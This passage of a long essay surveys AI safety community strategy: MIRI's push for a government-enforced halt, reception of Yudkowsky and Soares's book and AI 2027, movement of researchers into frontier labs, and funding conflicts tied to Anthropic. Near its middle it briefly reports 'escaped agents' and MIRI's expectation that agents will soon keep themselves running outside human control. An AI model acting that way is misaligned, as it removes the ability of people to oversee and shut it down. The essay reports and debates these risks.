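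Another commenter had been arguing with MIRI since at least 2011, when he thought it overconfident about how quickly it could solve alignment, and he now thought it overconfident that nobody could. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments did not step in. The commenter put the chance of losing most of the future's value through a failure of alignment at about 50 per cent, and considered that more than enough to justify a pause, so the two sides agreed about slowing down despite their different odds. The difference matters more for what else one would give up. Someone at 90 per cent will see little use in ordinary safety research and may accept a risk of war to enforce a ban, while someone at 50 per cent has more reason to keep other plans going.

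One commenter in the same thread worried that if MIRI staked its reputation on alignment being very hard, and AI systems then seemed to become well behaved, the public might stop listening to it about anything. This could happen even if the progress was not real, because most people could not tell the difference. Everyone else who had called for a pause might lose credibility too. Another commenter replied that people ought to trust MIRI less if it turns out to be wrong. A MIRI staff member agreed, and added that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he thought researchers could solve alignment in time. He also pointed out that politicians need not accept MIRI's whole view, because they can check for themselves that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it.

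That is a good answer on honesty, but it doesn't reduce the risk to other organisations. In 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents raised alarm, which spared MIRI the loss of credibility its critic feared, though it doesn't settle how hard alignment is.

Some readers also found the strategy demoralising. One wrote that MIRI's "giving up" had discouraged young people who might have solved the problem. Another, who had been discouraged himself, replied that MIRI should do what it thinks will work, regardless of how its candour affects recruits.

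The sharpest disagreement about governments came from inside MIRI, in a dissent Thiergart added to the strategy update. She accepted a short-term push on policy but argued that MIRI's real advantage was research. She wanted MIRI to add empirical staff and to replace philosophical arguments aimed at the public with technical ones aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the labs. She expected persuading the labs and building an academic consensus to achieve more than regulation within one to three years. MIRI's governance team did some of what she asked for, including work on safety standards. Her forecast has held up rather well. Three years later, no government had come close to imposing a halt, while more than a thousand people at the labs had signed a letter about slowing down.

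At that stage, MIRI's evidence that governments could be persuaded to act mostly showed that politicians were paying attention. A senator who asks sixteen experts for their p(doom) has heard of the problem, but he hasn't promised to give up anything to address it. MIRI partly allowed for this, writing that even if politicians refused at first, the groundwork might be useful after a major AI disaster that people survived.

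The last step of the argument depends on the alternatives to a halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the governance team compared four possible futures, including light regulation like today's and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. They found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except the one in which countries build an off switch for AI development and then use it. In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a model agreement that would cap the computation used to train an AI system and restrict certain kinds of research.

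Countries might sign such a treaty and cheat. Very large data centres are hard to hide from foreign intelligence services, even before inspectors arrive, so a cap on the biggest training runs is probably enforceable if the major powers want it. New methods that achieve more with fewer chips are much harder to police. That is a good reason for the model agreement to cover research as well as hardware, but including research makes the agreement more intrusive and harder to win support for.

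It is also unclear when the halt would end. MIRI says it wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, but admits that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to continue. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should find ways to make humans more intelligent before attempting alignment at all. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether gene editing could do this within a few decades or would take generations. On either view, the halt would have to outlast many governments, making it much longer than what most people mean by a pause.

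### The book and AI 2027

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. It reached the New York Times bestseller list. MIRI has not reported how many copies were sold, and said it did not expect to make money from sales. Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon all endorsed the book. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*). MIRI also says that several members of Congress told its staff the book had influenced their thinking, though this is hard for outsiders to check.

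People who already took the danger seriously were less united about the book. Habryka liked it and said it stressed many of the points he cared about most. In the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier called it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. She noted that Yudkowsky had formed his views when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and had reached the same conclusions about systems that learn from data. She thought his argument might be weaker for today's models because they learn from human writing, which is full of human values.

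Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied under the 2025 appeal that the type of system had never been important to the argument. He said any AI powerful enough to end wars or cure ageing would be very hard to align, and that growing it from data makes this harder because its makers understand it less. He compared the situation to playing against a chess program, where nobody can predict the program's moves but everyone knows it will win. The comparison works for an AI's ability, but it does less to answer Collier's point about what an AI would want, because a chess program's goal is never in doubt. Sabien said the book's online supplement deals with her point at length.

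Another forum user thought it reasonable to say that advanced AI would be hard to make safe, but objected to the book's much stronger claim that it would almost certainly kill everyone. The user suggested that an AI might win and then strike a deal with people, or might have no aims of its own and remain a tool. The gap between these claims is the main difficulty for readers who share the worry but reject the remedy. They can want strict rules for AI and still think that a worldwide ban backed by the threat of force is justified only if the authors are nearly certain and right. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written for the AI company Mechanize, went further and treated the book's case as one that no evidence could refute.

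The scenario AI 2027 reached more people than the book. A small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published it in April 2025 as a free website designed by Lightcone Infrastructure. By the end of the year it had more than 9 million views. Lightcone estimates that around 100 million people read or watched something about it, and reports that the US vice president read it. Habryka thinks its dates are too early, but considers it the most important non-commercial effort of 2025 to make people face powerful AI. He claims about 30 per cent of the credit for Lightcone, compared with 7 per cent for its work marketing the book. Those shares are guesses by an interested party. Ranking AI 2027 above the book is plausible, though, because it was free and told a story with dates in it, and readers could find it gripping without supporting a treaty.

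The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how public discussion of an AI apocalypse faded after 2023, as people got used to AI at work and at school. Traffic to LessWrong rose sharply in 2023 and then fell, and in autumn 2024 the site had about 40,000 logged-out and 4,000 logged-in visitors a week, according to a reply under *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*. The site's busiest year was 2025, when it had almost twice as many users as in previous years and about 65 per cent more visits. Some users came because chatbots recommended the site. New submissions more than tripled, and many broke its rules on text written by AI.

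### How far governments had moved by late 2026

By December 2025, MIRI was spending more of its time with policymakers in Washington, and Bourgon had just testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. The next spring, Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on the threat from AI and told viewers that there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) quotes this remark and introduces a daily news service from MIRI. The service also covers jobs, privacy and robots, in the hope that readers interested in those subjects will go on to read about the risk of extinction.

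The AI companies moved first. MIRI reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported having the ability to slow or temporarily halt AI development so that society and alignment research could catch up. In August both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter from lab employees, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). The companies' position is close to MIRI's 2024 request for an off switch, but far from the shutdown. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*), and extinction became a common subject in the news.

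Governments had done less. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reports that the US and China began a dialogue on AI in September and that six AI companies reached an accord with the White House in October, but neither is a treaty to stop training more capable systems. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) was still asking governments in late September to start acting.

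In its most recent posts, MIRI treats Coxon's resignation, the employees' letter and the summer's escaped agents as an opportunity to press its case. Scher wrote a new policy statement, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf, and another memo lists signs that China would negotiate. In a further memo, MIRI responds to the argument that someone could always unplug a rogue AI. It expects that agents will soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control, after which it might be too late to build an off switch that works.

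## Joining the frontier AI labs or opposing them

Some people at the companies MIRI wants to stop came from the hub. Evan Hubinger spent years at MIRI before joining Anthropic, where he runs a team that studies AI models by making them misbehave. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped run it until July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024). Early in 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, joined that November to help design the "constitution", which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have.

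Others left the labs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, quit OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as its systems grew more powerful. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand.

People close to the Berkeley community also helped Anthropic get started. A group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic, which was meant to put safety first. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical forum post, says that prominent people in AI safety urged engineers to apply and that wealthy allies invested. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the early investors, and FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

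### How many people went

The best career data come from MATS, the Berkeley training programme once called SERI MATS. In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had finished its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment or in controlling AI systems, and 29 per cent did alignment research independently. Only one worked on capabilities, which means making AI more powerful, though two more people gave that answer too late to be included in the statistics. Two of these three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

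By early 2026 MATS had trained 446 people and reported that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. It later reported 75 per cent for everyone who took part before 2026.

None of these numbers shows how many people went to the labs, because MATS puts a safety researcher at Anthropic in the same category as one at a nonprofit. Someone who reviewed the profiles of more than 600 alumni from nine fellowships, a third of them from MATS, estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. This quick count left out the safety teams, where most of the hub's recruits would presumably go. Nobody seems to have counted the older staff of places like MIRI and Open Philanthropy. The data also can't show what people would have done without the training, and alumni who went on to build more powerful AI may have been less willing to answer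 a survey from an alignment programme.

The labs offer recruits jobs and high salaries. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026) that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. He thought a junior engineer at a frontier lab, in safety or otherwise, could expect around $350,000 a year, while research scientists at the nonprofit FAR had been earning $100,000 to $170,000.

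People who defend joining the labs usually rely on three claims: that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful people help build it, that careful people inside a leading lab can do research and influence rules in ways outsiders can't, and that those people will keep their judgement once they work there.

### Whether powerful AI is coming anyway

Kidd bases the first claim on economics. He expects companies full of AI agents to outcompete anyone who sticks to safer, narrower systems. The ban on human cloning is the closest thing he can find to a successful worldwide ban, and cloning never promised the same profits. He would like countries to introduce advanced AI slowly, over about ten years, but he strongly doubts that anyone could shut it down.

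In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith says the technology Anthropic is building has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He doesn't think cures and economic growth justify building superintelligence with today's knowledge. The only defence he finds plausible is that someone else would build it otherwise. That defence holds only if governments fail to stop everyone at once, and he would like them to succeed. One reader called the essay a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic.

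Carlsmith also considers whether Anthropic should stop on its own, as it would want every other company to. He thinks it shouldn't, because some competitors have made clear they would continue regardless. But he can imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or published safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

In December 2022, Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people in AI safety had dismissed slowing down as impossible without seriously trying it. She pointed out that societies had held back other valuable technologies, including nuclear power and some kinds of genetic engineering. She also questioned the idea of a race, since nobody gains by being first to build something that kills everyone.

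Nuclear power is a better example than cloning because there was a lot of money in it. It shows that rules and public fear can slow down a profitable technology, which weakens the claim that nothing can be done. But many countries kept building reactors, so it is much weaker evidence that the whole world could stop such a technology, as MIRI's halt would require.

In the messages published as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka wrote that the rationalist, EA and alignment communities had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have felt better about a world without any of these labs, though he was quite uncertain. He also suspected that people worried about AI had produced a large share of the progress towards it, which would mean that the people saying AI was coming anyway had helped to bring it closer.

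This is a strong argument against starting another lab in 2015 or 2021, but it matters less to someone choosing a job in 2025. By then the companies had more money and momentum than the hub could have provided or removed.

### What insiders can do

Carlsmith lists things a frontier company is unusually well placed to do, such as studying alignment on the newest models, publishing evidence of alarming behaviour, setting an example for the industry and supporting regulation. He thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do them, and that the benefit probably outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the race. But he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing these things when they would seriously hurt its business. This is a large exception, because having a careful company in the lead would matter most in those cases.

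How much researchers need a job at a lab depends on what they study. Kidd says that people outside the labs do excellent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because the freely available models are about as capable as the best ones were a short while ago. He thinks researchers need the newest systems more when they study whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one, since some failures appear only as models improve.

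Carlsmith raises a different objection to his own job. He thinks most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions don't help with that. He answers that a system could also do great harm while following badly written instructions, and that many cases fall between plain obedience and plain disobedience. The wording might also affect whether powerful people can misuse an AI. These are reasonable grounds for somebody to do the work, and he argues that his background suits him to it.

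Safety research can also make AI more useful and so speed up its development. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones those people prefer. Researchers worried about alignment helped develop the technique, and it made chatbots much easier to sell. Habryka guessed that it had greatly increased investment in AI and perhaps started an arms race between Microsoft and Google. Kidd is unsure whether it sped AI up unnecessarily, and suspects that someone else would soon have thought of it. He even says that all safety work is capabilities work, which makes the low number of MATS alumni in "capabilities" less reassuring.

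Habryka thought that unless one trusted Anthropic's leaders, the company was just another competitor in the race. *Anthropic AI made the right call* (2024), a LessWrong post, argues that an extra competitor may help. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge what it liked and attract enormous investment, whereas several similar companies would have to share the money and accept lower profits. The argument assumes that investors have a roughly fixed amount to spend, but competition seems to have attracted more money to the whole industry.

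A reader of Carlsmith's essay complained that it ignored the option of opposing the labs, and suggested that Carlsmith could work for a treaty as a lobbyist or diplomat. Carlsmith does discuss whether restraint should be the main goal. He thinks people also need to learn how to make AI safe, because that would be the purpose of a pause, and that a company can help bring about restraint by sharing what it knows. He admits that Anthropic already employs a worrying share of the people who care about safety, and that he is making this worse.

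Insiders' influence also varies by company. A commenter under *Talent needs in technical AI safety* had talked to staff at several labs and thought Anthropic's culture might be worth investing in and DeepMind's leaders were at least roughly in the right place. The commenter had the impression that there was no hope of changing anything at OpenAI.

People can also check some of a lab's work without taking a job there. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's reporting on its models' risks. The weakness of such reviews is that Anthropic takes part voluntarily.

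### Whether insiders keep their judgement

Habryka's sharpest criticism of Anthropic concerned its leaders' character. As he understood it, the company planned to do a lot of capabilities research, earn influence and then behave better than everyone else. That plan required trust in its leaders, and he could judge their moral character only slightly better than he had been able to judge that of FTX's leaders. He wasn't accusing Anthropic of fraud, but the Berkeley community had badly misjudged people who shared its language and friends, and he saw little reason to think its judgment had improved.

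The plan leaves a lot to judgement. Karnofsky, speaking for himself in an interview that a commenter quotes, said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. He had no fixed rule for an AI that *might* be dangerous, but would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether the world would take it seriously or laugh and carry on. His answer is sensible, but staff would have to decide under great commercial pressure, with no agreed rule to hold them to.

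Carlsmith took some precautions. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and that he could otherwise publish freely as long as he made clear he was speaking for himself. If he couldn't write what he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. He already had a public record of his views, which would make it easier for others to notice if they shifted. He did not promise to keep the same views, since he might learn something at Anthropic that ought to change them.

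His shares caused more argument. On LessWrong, a reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why someone who might have to call a model unsafe would accept pay that loses value if he does. An Anthropic employee answered that shares hardly affected his own decisions, and that his friends, status and wish not to upset people influenced him more. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that sways them. Someone else thought the company might take a warning more seriously if the person giving it also stood to lose money.

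Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real and that he would take the shares anyway, at least for now. He wanted to be able to donate, but he also mentioned freedom, his family and perhaps having children. He might give the shares up later if his role or the situation changed. His candour is unusual, though it doesn't remove the incentive. The employee's point about friends and status may be more serious, because it is harder to stop caring what colleagues think than to sell shares.

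### The promise about the frontier

Outsiders had already had one chance to see whether Anthropic's caution would last, in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 and announced that the new models set industry benchmarks. Some people had believed Anthropic would never release the best model available, because doing so pushes competitors to hurry. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a forum post from that summer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given Moskovitz the impression that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern had come away from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 believing that Anthropic would build the best models for research but release only second-best ones.

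Hubinger defended Anthropic, his employer, in the comments under *Anthropic AI made the right call*. He wrote that he had talked regularly to senior staff before he joined and had never heard of such a promise. They had told him they wanted to think carefully about when to release models, and he took this as a general thought about strategy. He attributed the rest to an honest misunderstanding that grew as people repeated it. A critic replied that another Anthropic employee remembered the idea as widespread in 2022, but Hubinger thought this referred to the same general talk about strategy.

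Others defended Anthropic by arguing that Claude 3 was only slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-4, so the company had broken no promise. Critics replied that Anthropic had advertised a bigger improvement, and that nobody could hold a company to its word if its public statements didn't count. A commenter under *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* later asked whether Anthropic had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art. Anthropic undercut the defence by replying that it had no such policy, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out.

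Carlsmith thinks there is some evidence that early investors got the impression Anthropic had made a commitment, and that breaking one would be a bad sign. He also notes that Anthropic had previously held back to its own real disadvantage, so its reluctance was probably genuine. He distinguishes breaking a promise from benefiting from a reluctance that was sincere but did not last.

There is no sign of a firm public promise, and outsiders can't tell whether Amodei changed his mind or had never been as definite as his listeners thought. Carlsmith's distinction may well clear Anthropic of dishonesty, but it offers less reassurance about what the company will do next, because Anthropic became less cautious once competition grew intense. One commenter had found it implausible from the start that a company with billions in investment would hold itself back for long. Another pointed out that the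 promise seemed more believable before ChatGPT, when there was far less money to be made. Anthropic could have cleared up the confusion with a short public statement after the launch, and people who otherwise defended it were disappointed that it didn't.

The same dispute later came up over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules about the safeguards it needs before it trains or releases more powerful models. In 2024 a commenter predicted that readers would expect the policy to force a pause and that Anthropic would then decide its safeguards were good enough. By the time Carlsmith wrote, critics complained that the company had quietly weakened some of the rules. He had not studied the changes and thought they might be reasonable, but he took them as a reminder of how little one can rely on voluntary policies.

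### Sam Altman at Lighthaven

In autumn 2025 a former donor complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that Lightcone's campus, Lighthaven, had hosted an event with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a speaker. According to the donor, Habryka said when asked about it that Lightcone would even rent the campus to AI labs recruiting people for capabilities work, perhaps at a higher price as a kind of tax. The donor had given money to a place that promises to improve humanity's long-term future, and felt no more inclined to support a venue run this way than a Marriott hotel. Some of the donor's friends also regretted their donations.

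Forum users voted the post down, though much of it concerned a private quarrel with Habryka that readers found hard to follow. The question about the labs was fair. Habryka had closed the Lightcone Offices partly because he feared he was helping harmful projects, yet two years later he was willing to take bookings from companies he considered dangerous.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the customer pays the full cost. The old offices were a gift to their members, while a lab that rents Lighthaven could hold the same event at a hotel. But donors covered about a ninth of Lighthaven's costs in 2025, so a lab paying the usual rate would have received a small subsidy from people who gave money to reduce the danger from such labs. A surcharge of about an eighth would have removed the subsidy on average, though it would not have satisfied donors who object to helping labs recruit at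 any price.

### Anthropic's money and its critics

The labs' staff may soon pay for much of the hub. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion, almost ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not promised the money to AI safety in particular.

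Other employees have a strong incentive to give. One wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that Anthropic matches fairly early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. A fairly early employee with $10 million in shares could give $5 million, and Anthropic would add $15 million. Later employees get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of their shares.

Lab employees already help to decide who receives grants. Manifund, which helped to run The Curve, gives budgets to individuals who choose grants on its behalf, and says many of the best of them have worked at labs. In 2023 Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, was one of several who directed money to Apollo Research, a new organisation that later tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Manifund says this money made up a significant part of Apollo's early funding. There is no sign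 that the grants affected the tests. For 2026 Manifund asked lab employees to contribute some of their own money, now that they could sell shares.

These donors could make the hub less dependent on Moskovitz, whose foundation still supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety in early 2025. But they would probably share some of the same blind spots. A person with most of their wealth in Anthropic shares can fund alignment research without losing anything, and the research may even improve the company's products. If the same person pays for a successful campaign to halt AI development, the shares will lose much of their value, leaving the person with less to donate later. Critics of the labs therefore expect these donors to favour technical research and leave groups like MIRI underfunded.

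This can happen without any donor acting in bad faith. People who chose to work at Anthropic mostly believe its approach can succeed, and they will naturally fund others who think so. Grantees may also soften their criticism before anyone asks them to, much as Lightcone once planned its spending around what FTX seemed to want.

Owning a stake doesn't always have this effect. Tallinn invested early in Anthropic and has been one of the main supporters of Lightcone, whose leader is among the company's harshest critics. Moskovitz has given to MIRI. But both men were rich before Anthropic existed, and neither works alongside its staff. An employee could get closer to their position by selling the shares before choosing what to fund, because they would then lose nothing if a campaign against the company succeeded.
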